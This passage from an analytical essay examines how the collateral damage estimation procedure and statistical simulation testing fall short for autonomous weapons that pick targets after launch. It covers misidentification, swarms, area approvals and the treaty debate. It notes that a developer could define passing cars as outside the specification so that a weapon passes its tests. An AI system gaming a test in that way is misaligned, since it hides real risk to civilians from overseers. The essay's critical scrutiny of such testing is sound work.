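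The bound also applies only to the version of the software tested. If engineers find a violation, fix it and repeat the same 300 runs, a clean result shows only that the weapon can now handle those 300. They need to draw new runs to learn how it performs in other scenarios.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose an adaptive search makes 30,000 runs and finds no violation. The tester cannot divide 3 by 30,000 to get an upper bound on the violation rate, because the program chose each run based on earlier ones. It might have spent 29,000 runs on variations of a single turn. Lee and colleagues say that when a search finds no near collision, it is uncertain whether none was reachable or the algorithm missed one.

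A search that finds no violations is still some evidence that the software complies, especially if the same search program quickly finds faults that engineers have planted in a copy of the software. But the strength of that evidence is hard to quantify.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that passing the hardest cases doesn't generally show that an automated driving system can be trusted with easier ones, and found that eight autopilots lacked the consistency this inference would require. A weapon could have the same problem. Suppose its software forecasts a vehicle's movement only above 5 meters per second. The weapon would hold fire when a vehicle drove fast toward a house, but might launch at one approaching at 4 meters per second. During a 10-second flight, that vehicle would go from 150 to 110 meters from the house, which is inside the 120-meter radius.

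*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) proposes trying the most difficult tasks first and, if they expose no failures, spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs. For the weapon, the second step would mean testing speeds across the whole range from 0 to 20 meters per second, including the easy ones.

A tester can also combine a search with random sampling. In the first example, the search showed that the driver's turn matters, so the tester could make the driver turn in half of the runs instead of a tenth, and count each violation that follows a turn as a fifth of a violation. This technique, called importance sampling, estimates the original failure rate from fewer runs. It works badly if the search has missed another kind of failure, because the tester won't know to sample that kind more often.

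### How often does the driver turn?

All these failure rates depend on the simulator, even when the weapon's software stays the same. In the example, the driver turns toward the house in 1 run out of 10, and the weapon breaks the rule in about 1.1 percent of runs. If the house is the driver's home and he turns half the time, the rate is about 5.5 percent. If he knows the rule and heads for the nearest house whenever he hears an aircraft, it is about 11 percent.

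Lee and colleagues had unusually good data on ordinary behavior. Their model of two-aircraft encounters came from many radar records from across the national airspace. But they assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. They also left out the early warnings pilots receive about nearby traffic, and said that some of the sudden maneuvers in their results were therefore even rarer in reality than in the model.

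Comparable data on civilians in a war seem hard to get. The procedure's population tables don't cover how people move, and people's habits may change within hours once bombs start falling. A tester could use video from past operations, but the people who are hardest to see from above would be missing from that data too.

The enemy is even harder to model because he can respond to the weapon. A fighter who learns that the weapon holds fire near houses will presumably stay near houses. A probability estimated from last year's campaign may then be useless, and so may a search for the "most likely" failure. It would be more honest to run the test against several kinds of enemy and report a failure rate for each. A commander could then see, for instance, that the weapon is fairly reliable against drivers who don't know about it but performs poorly against those who do.

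### Why range trials can't fill the gap

Live trials would avoid some of these guesses, but testers cannot stage the most important cases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exclude live-fire training from the procedure because of the risk the procedure accepts, and leave such training to each service's range regulations and peacetime safety rules.

The exclusion mentions training events but not weapons tests, so a test planner could argue that the procedure still applies to tests. But it would be strange to expose people to more danger in a test than in training. No responsible range officer would let a volunteer stand just outside a Level 3 radius, where the risk of a serious wound can be almost 10 percent, to find out whether the weapon holds fire.

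Testers can run parts of the test separately. They can fire missiles with inert warheads at remote-controlled trucks near empty houses, because they need only positions to check the distance rule. They can also fly the weapon's sensors, without a missile, over volunteers who act as villagers. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, which combines real equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces. In such a test, a real truck could drive past a family that exists only in the data the weapon receives.

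Live firings are too expensive to provide enough data. Twenty shots would be a large test program for a costly missile, and if all of them succeeded, they would support the same upper bound of about 14 percent as the 20 simulated launches.

Live trials are more useful for checking the simulator. Sofia and colleagues recommend gathering evidence in stages, first in software alone, then on real hardware, and finally in the real world, and checking which simulated failures are likely to occur in actual use. For the moving vehicle, testers could repeat the run the search returned. They would turn a remote-controlled truck toward an empty house, launch an inert missile 2 seconds late, and measure how far the truck was from the house when the missile hit. If the distance is about 100 meters, the simulator predicted this run correctly and the fault is real. If it is 125 meters, the engineers should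 find out why before they rely on the other 30,000 runs.

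## Which assumptions fail when the weapon selects its own target?

A simulator that predicted every truck and missile correctly would still omit whatever the procedure omits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list most of these omissions under "limitations and exclusions" in the 2015 edition, and a few more are implicit in the steps. Most are reasonable when people plan the strike, because someone else in the process deals with what the analyst ignores. If a weapon picks its target after launch, there may be no one left to do that.

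### Identification comes from outside

The analyst relies on someone else to identify the target, and stops if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow many kinds of evidence for this identification, including visual recognition, electronic signals, biometric data and friend-or-foe systems, which send a coded radio query and wait for the right reply. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs defined positive identification as reasonable certainty about a "functionally and geospatially defined object of attack", meaning a particular thing in a particular place.

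This division of labor is sensible because the intelligence staff know the enemy, the analyst knows the warhead, and each may notice the other's errors. For example, an analyst who outlines a supposed barracks may see a playground behind it and question the identification.

An autonomous weapon starts with a description, such as "military truck", and looks for something that fits. The same software may then measure the distance to the nearest civilians. If it mistakes a bakery van for a military truck and detects nobody else within the radius, the collateral damage estimate is Low, and the strike could get a perfect score on distance, fuze and approval even though it killed the civilian driver.

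How often an autonomous weapon mistakenly attacks civilian vehicles depends on how many are in the area. Suppose its software recognizes 90 percent of military trucks and mistakes 1 civilian truck in 1,000 for a military one. In a district with 5 military trucks and 500 civilian trucks, it would flag an average of 4.5 military trucks and 0.5 civilian ones, so about 1 attack in 10 would hit a civilian truck. With 5,000 civilian trucks, it would flag an average of 5 of them, and more than half of the attacks would hit civilian trucks, even though the software's error rates are the same. A planner who starts with intelligence about one truck at one address largely avoids this problem because he isn't searching thousands of trucks for a match.

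Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the situation. When in doubt, the law presumes that a person is a civilian, and it has a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. But Schmitt and Schauss point out that armies have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, and they leave it to the reasonable commander to decide how much doubt is too much. Requiring a higher confidence score from the weapon therefore may not solve the problem, because a fixed score of 0.95 might be too low for a truck outside a hospital and too high for one that is firing rockets at a town.

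A sharper camera would not settle some doubts about whether a person is a fighter. A man carrying a rifle toward an insurgent camp may be one, or he may carry the rifle because the area is full of robbers.

A second repair is to restrict the weapon to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and rocket launchers. Schmitt and Schauss explain that other objects are lawful targets only while they qualify as military objectives, so someone who attacks a house where fighters once stored weapons has to know whether they still use it or will use it again. The restriction avoids that question, but it also prevents the weapon from attacking much of an enemy force that drives pickup trucks and sleeps in houses.

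The third is to have a person confirm each target over a radio link. This restores the outside check, but it slows the weapon somewhat and relies on a link that the enemy can jam. It is probably the best repair for any target that isn't plainly military, but people also misidentify targets. CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one of its examples, troops mistook a group of girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. A tester should therefore also measure how often the person confirming the target is wrong.

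### A weapon that works as designed

In both editions, the analyst assumes that weapons will function as designed. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff added the words "including guidance systems". The tables allow for ordinary scatter around the aimpoint but not for a bomb whose fins jam.

Leaving out malfunctions is a tolerable simplification for a guided bomb. They are presumably rare, and a malfunctioning bomb could land almost anywhere, so a slightly larger radius would do little good. Even so, malfunctions accounted for 22 percent of the harmful cases in McNeal's figures.

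A bomb's guidance steers it to a point that somebody chose, while an autonomous weapon's guidance also chooses the point. Suppose the manufacturer promised no more than 1 false identification per 1,000 civilian trucks, and the weapon mistakes a bakery van for a target and kills the baker. The estimate omits this death whether the error counts as a malfunction, which the procedure excludes, or as performance within specification, which leaves the analyst nothing to correct.

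The instruction does contain a useful precedent for making planners consider what happens if the weapon goes to the wrong place. If a fertilizer plant stands near the target but the analyst has found a way to keep the weapon's effects off it, no plume analysis is necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still require a warning box on the strike graphic because the weapon might hit the plant by mistake, and the commander may ask for the plume analysis anyway.

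Planners could list the most dangerous things an autonomous weapon could hit in error. The list may be very long, because a small drone that flies at 30 meters per second and has 20 minutes of battery left can reach anything within 36 kilometers. Designers can shorten the list with a separate device that disarms the warhead outside a set boundary. With this device, some weapons would be lost, and an enemy who can fake navigation signals would have a new way to interfere. The weapon could also still mistakenly hit a civilian vehicle, such as a bakery van, inside the boundary.

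The same paragraph also excludes "altered delivery tactics based on operator judgment". If a pilot comes in from a different direction because of ground fire, the estimate doesn't cover the change. An autonomous weapon may adjust its approach on every flight. Its developers can forbid this, which makes the weapon easier to shoot down, or have it recalculate the estimate after each adjustment.

### The car nobody predicted

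The procedure leaves out passers-by whose presence forces cannot predict, though they may not be rare. Suppose a road runs past the aimpoint, the hazard area has a radius of 40 meters, and a car passes every 20 seconds on average at 15 meters per second. Each car spends about 5 seconds inside the hazard area. If the cars arrive at random, at least one is inside about 23 percent of the time, but the collateral damage estimate can still be Low.

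People cope with this by watching the road and waiting for a gap. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff made commanders at all levels responsible for trying to find civilian gatherings and keeping strikes away from them where possible. The analyst could leave the passing car out of the estimate partly because someone else was supposed to watch for it.

An autonomous weapon's sensors may provide the only view of the target area. The exclusion covers only "unknown" civilians, and a car that the weapon's camera has detected is no longer unknown. A tester could therefore reasonably require the weapon to count everyone its sensors detect, right up to detonation. Without that requirement, a developer could treat passing cars as outside the specification, and the weapon could pass the test even if it tracked a car into the hazard area on camera and then struck.

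One drawback of this requirement is that the weapon will often hold fire. If a car passes every 2 seconds instead of every 20, the hazard area is empty only about 7 percent of the time, and a missile with a 10-second flight has to predict those gaps. The requirement also doesn't protect people the camera can't see.

The procedure's exclusion of secondary explosions is harder to fix. The 2009 list of exclusions did not mention them, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff added them in 2015 and told commanders to remain aware of the extra risk. A commander can do that if he knows he is attacking an ammunition depot, but a weapon permitted to attack "military trucks" can't tell whether a covered truck is carrying blankets or rockets.

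The cautious approach is to assume the target carries rockets and use a larger radius. If the radius grows from 40 to 120 meters, the hazard area becomes nine times as large, but the procedure doesn't provide the larger figure, so someone has to invent it. The alternative is to forbid attacks on fuel and ammunition vehicles, which may be the ones the commander most wants to destroy.

### The missing last look

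The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates perishable, but they let analysts work from photographs that are 90 days old. This makes sense because the photographs show where the buildings are, and somebody looks at the place and identifies the target again just before the attack.

A weapon that searches for two hours may remove the last check by a person who would notice that a camp of tents had appeared since the photograph was taken. The search itself adds little to the photograph's age.

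The weapon can observe structures with its own camera, but its software must determine which ones count as homes. Under the 2015 rules, analysts are to include tents and disregard a structure only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen, a dilapidated shack or a building with no roof. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a trained imagery analyst to make this decision when there is time. A programmer could easily turn the examples into a filter that excludes every roofless building, even though families may be living in such buildings after a month of shelling.

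One fix is to let the permission expire, say 20 minutes after a person last looked at the area. Another is to make the weapon compare its sensor data with its stored map and hold fire if they differ. Both fixes shorten the weapon's useful time over the target. With the second, snow, parked buses and moved haystacks would also make the weapon hold fire, and it would do so most often in the middle of a battle, when maps are out of date.

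### Guns, rockets and small drones

The exemption for direct-fire weapons covers guns and also 2.75-inch rockets fired from aircraft. In 2009, the Joint Chiefs of Staff justified it partly by "operational practicality", a phrase they dropped in 2015. That justification is still a good one, because a tank crew that has just seen an enemy tank cannot stop to draw a radius. The crew still has to apply the law of war, but it relies on the gunner's judgment instead of the estimate.

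A machine gun's exemption from collateral damage estimation is hard to defend when a robot fires the gun. The robot lacks what a human gunner provides, and a computer can do the calculations in the time available.

The exemption is less clear for newer weapons. A loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives into a target, resembles none of the exemption's examples. The Joint Chiefs of Staff exempt direct fire because the danger comes from where the rounds land and not from the explosion. By that reasoning, a loitering munition needs an estimate because it hurts bystanders by exploding. So does a quadcopter that drops grenades, while a quadcopter with a rifle would be exempt. A developer could argue that a loitering munition should also be exempt because it flies straight at what its camera sees, much as a rocket flies at what the pilot sees, and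 has a smaller warhead than the rocket.

The tables are also supposed to cover every conventional munition in the US inventory, so a loitering munition that US forces own should have an entry, but outsiders can't check whether it does. According to Just Security, the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, and people routinely confuse it with narrower terms such as "operator-supervised systems".

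The best fix is to limit the exemption to weapons that a person aims and fires. Someone would then have to produce hazard distances for guns that choose their own targets. Bullets that miss the target keep going, so most of the danger lies in a long strip behind it, and the hazard area would not be a circle.

One could keep the exemption where civilians are rare or easy to recognize. CNA gives air defense and underwater warfare as examples. But identification is still a problem in air defense, where CNA's cases of friendly fire include a Patriot system that shot down a Navy aircraft.

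### When fifty weapons act at once

For a facility with several aimpoints, planners use the highest individual result as the overall result and don't combine the risks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of three aimpoints rated Level 2 Low, Level 3 Low and Level 4 Low, which make the whole target Level 4 Low.

Suppose a person is in a house at the edge of three hazard areas, and each explosion carries a 10 percent risk of seriously wounding them. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9^3). With ten explosions it would be about 65 percent. When people plan the strike, all three aimpoints appear on one graphic, so a careful analyst will see the house between them and ask for a different arrangement. When fifty weapons each pick a target and check only their own radius, no graphic shows the combined risk to the house.

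Autonomous weapons that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. If fifty are in use at once and the software mistakes a certain model of grain truck for a rocket launcher, they may all attack grain trucks before anyone has seen the result of the first strike. Fifty aircrews would also make mistakes, but probably not the same one within two minutes.

Each strike can also change the conditions for the next. The first explosion may bring neighbors into the street to help, so the second weapon's collateral damage estimate can be out of date after 30 seconds.

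The procedure already covers cluster munitions, which produce many explosions, by including the scatter of the bomblets in the weapon's radius. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not let analysts take such weapons beyond Level 3. By analogy, a swarm that may strike anywhere in a valley has a scatter the size of the valley. Unlike a bomblet, each member of the swarm is supposed to examine its target before it strikes, but at launch the planner knows only that the strikes may fall anywhere in the valley.

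Several repairs are possible:

- **Separate sectors.** Each weapon gets its own sector, with a gap of more than two radii between sectors, so nobody can be inside two hazard areas that belong to different weapons. The enemy can then park in the gaps.
- **A shared count.** The weapons report each strike and its estimated casualties, and all of them stop when the total reaches a limit. This needs a reliable radio network.
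- **A divided allowance.** If jamming is likely, planners can split the limit before launch. With ten weapons and a total of 5 casualties, at most five weapons can have an allowance of 1, and the other five may attack only when their estimate is zero. Any allowance that a weapon doesn't use is wasted.
- **A first strike alone.** One weapon attacks, people look at what it hit, and only then do they release the others. This is the best protection against a shared fault, and it gives away surprise.

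### The quick estimate by voice

The closest human counterpart to an estimate made after launch is the field estimate, which a controller, observer or aircrew makes quickly when a target may soon be gone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set conditions on this degraded form of estimation. Regional commanders decide who may use it, and those people must use the standard tables. A certified analyst must be in the approval chain, and someone should record the estimate. Field estimates are typically not allowed to use Level 4 of the procedure.

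The limit on Level 4 means the same strike can get different estimates depending on who does the estimating. Suppose an enemy mortar position is 40 meters from an occupied house, the Level 3 radius is 60 meters, and the Level 4 radius for a bomb that buries itself is 25 meters. An analyst in the operations center can continue to Level 4 and reach an estimate of Low, but a controller in the field has to stop at Level 3 with an estimate of High. The controller can then wait, choose a smaller weapon or ask for a formal estimate.

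An autonomous weapon could meet most of these conditions. It can store the tables, its log would be more complete than a voice call, and its software can stop at Level 3. Stopping there would be wise, because the Level 4 radius depends on the strength of the neighboring walls, and a camera shows only their surface.

The requirement for a certified analyst is the hardest to meet. If the weapon selects its target after the last human decision, no approval chain remains when it makes the estimate. An analyst could usefully certify the mission plan or the software beforehand, but could not then hear "one truck, nearest house 45 meters" and remember that children play in that house's courtyard. A weapon that met every other condition would still fall short of a mode that already carries extra risk.

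Captain Jonathan Henry, an Army officer writing for the Field Artillery Association, agrees that field estimates increase the risk to civilians, but he expects software to help. He argues that the collateral damage estimation method suits stationary targets visible in satellite images but can't adequately handle targets that appear suddenly. He also finds it hard to imagine anyone spending so much time on each strike in a large war. He thinks real-time AI estimates could protect civilians near a sudden target as well as a thorough analysis does.

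A field estimate is poor mainly because the person making it knows little about who is indoors, and faster arithmetic doesn't provide that information. Henry is right, though, that a slow method will lose out in a fast war, and he suggests that AI could also study patterns of life, which would help if there were enough time to observe them.

His other proposal, a warhead whose effect the crew can adjust, seems sounder because a smaller explosion endangers fewer people whether or not the software has detected them.

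### Approving an area instead of a target

A commander who approves an ordinary strike can see the target, the aimpoint, the estimate and the assumptions behind it. If the weapon selects its target after launch, he has to approve the strike without seeing a target or aimpoint. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, when or where.

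The commander can still approve an area, a period and a class of targets, such as any rocket launcher in this valley until 16:00. A program can easily check all three limits. It is harder to see how he can judge proportionality, because the expected harm and the expected advantage both depend on which launcher the weapon finds.

Schmitt and Schauss discuss a treaty rule under which attacking an object must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. They say this condition is often neglected. In their example, some enemy troops will cross a remote bridge, but it is unclear whether destroying the bridge would affect the enemy's operations at all.

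The same doubt applies to a class of targets. A launcher that is about to fire on a city justifies more risk to civilians than one that has broken down and is on a trailer. If the commander sets a single limit for the first launcher, it will permit too much harm in an attack on the second, and if he sets it for the second, it may keep the weapon from stopping the first. The safest fix is to set the lower limit and have the weapon refer exceptions to a person, which again requires a radio link.

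### A worst case over 25 square kilometers

The procedure's Outline Method lets an analyst assess a strike without an aimpoint. The analyst draws the radius outward from the edge of the whole target and looks for collateral objects inside the line. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend the method during target development, when planners don't yet know the points of impact. The points of impact are also unknown when a weapon searches an area for its target, since it could strike anywhere in that area.

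Suppose a loitering munition with a hazard radius of 40 meters may attack military trucks anywhere in a square 5 kilometers on each side. The hazard area is the whole square plus a 40-meter border, or about 25.8 square kilometers. One inhabited house in that area makes the result High. This is extremely cautious, because the house is in danger only if the weapon strikes within 40 meters of it, and a circle of that radius covers only 0.02 percent of the square. The method works much better for an enemy base, where there may be no civilian houses inside the fence.

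When the Outline Method gives a High result, analysts turn to the individual aimpoints. Here there are none, but planners can treat every spot as a possible aimpoint and block those within 40 meters of a house. With 200 houses, this blocks at most 1 square kilometer, or 4 percent of the land, which seems to leave the weapon plenty of room.

Trucks and houses tend to be in the same places. Suppose the square contains 10 kilometers of road, and 100 of the houses stand along it, each 10 meters from the road and 100 meters from the next. Each house blocks about 77 meters of road, so together they block 7.7 of the 10 kilometers. The weapon may then strike almost anywhere in the square, but less than a quarter of the road is open to it, and the trucks are likely to be on the road. If the crew could reduce the warhead's radius to 15 meters, each house would block only about 22 meters, and 78 percent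 of the road would be open.

So far, the example has assumed that people stay at home. If they may have left the house since anyone last looked, the blocked circle has to grow. At 1 meter per second, a slow walk, it grows like this:

| Time since the last look | Radius to block around each house | Area blocked by one house |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 0.005 km² |
| 1 minute | 100 m | 0.03 km² |
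| 5 minutes | 340 m | 0.36 km² |
| 10 minutes | 640 m | 1.3 km² |
| 1 hour | 3,640 m | 42 km² |

After 10 minutes, 200 scattered houses would block virtually the whole square. After an hour, a single house in the middle would do so.

This worst case is stricter than the procedure, which doesn't count pedestrians whose arrival nobody could predict. A human planner who hadn't looked for an hour would also fail it, so it isn't an objection to autonomous weapons in particular. But it means a permission lasting an hour is useful only if someone or something keeps monitoring the square. If only the weapon is monitoring it, the safety of the people there depends on how well the weapon can detect them.

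The commander also needs a casualty estimate for the area, which can differ greatly depending on whether it is an average or a maximum. Suppose planners consider 100 equally likely positions for a truck. The estimate is 0 casualties at 95 of them, 3 at another 4, and 30 at the last one, which is beside a school. The average is 0.42 casualties and the maximum is 30. Reporting 30 to the commander would be consistent with how a facility is assessed, since its overall level is that of its worst aimpoint. If the limit were 5, that one position would send the whole mission to a higher commander.

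Planners can exclude the area around the school from the map. The maximum then falls to 3, which is within the limit. A map with such exclusions is probably the best available form of advance approval, but the enemy will learn to park beside schools, and planners can exclude only the places they know about.

### Are these limits enough?

CNA makes the best case for relying on decisions people make before launch. In a 2018 study, it criticized the international talks on autonomous weapons for relying too heavily on a person at the trigger. It points to Afghanistan, where, from 2009, the international force paid more attention to civilians when planning operations, for example by establishing what normal life in an area looked like. According to CNA, the available data suggest that this and similar measures reduced civilian casualties without apparent harm to the missions. It recommends a "safety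 net" of targeting practice, policy and testing, and suggests using autonomous weapons first in missions where civilians are easy to distinguish from targets. If these weapons hit the wrong target less often than others, using them might count as a feasible precaution under the law.

The Afghan evidence is encouraging, but it comes from a war in which people planned more carefully and other people still made the final decision. It doesn't show how civilians would fare if planning improved but no person made that decision. CNA itself concludes that human judgment remains essential.

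It also warns against relying on rules alone, citing a study in which self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars although they were never at fault. That figure is too old to be a good guide to today's cars. The warning still applies to a weapon that stays within its permitted area, time period and target class but kills a family because it failed to predict that a driver would turn into a courtyard.

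US policy has leaned toward limiting and reviewing autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 relied mainly on a demanding review by senior officials, and neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". Michael Horowitz, the official then responsible for the policy, considered the basic approach sound.

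Human Rights Watch (2023) found similar shortcomings in the directive that replaced it. The new version does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers. These complaints do not rule out that limits could work, but they raise the worry that nobody outside the department can see whether a given weapon has any.

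Other critics want binding law. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, together with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, called for a treaty to be negotiated within a year that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

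The states that met in Geneva in November 2026 gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

The two camps partly agree, because the Red Cross would also accept restrictions for some weapons. Much depends on what "unpredictable" means. In the example of the 100 positions, the same munition has a worst case of 30 casualties on one map and 3 on the other, so a ban based only on the munition would treat the two missions alike. A harder problem for supporters of limits is that the lower figure holds only while the children are at the school, and an hour after launch there may be nobody who can tell whether they have moved.
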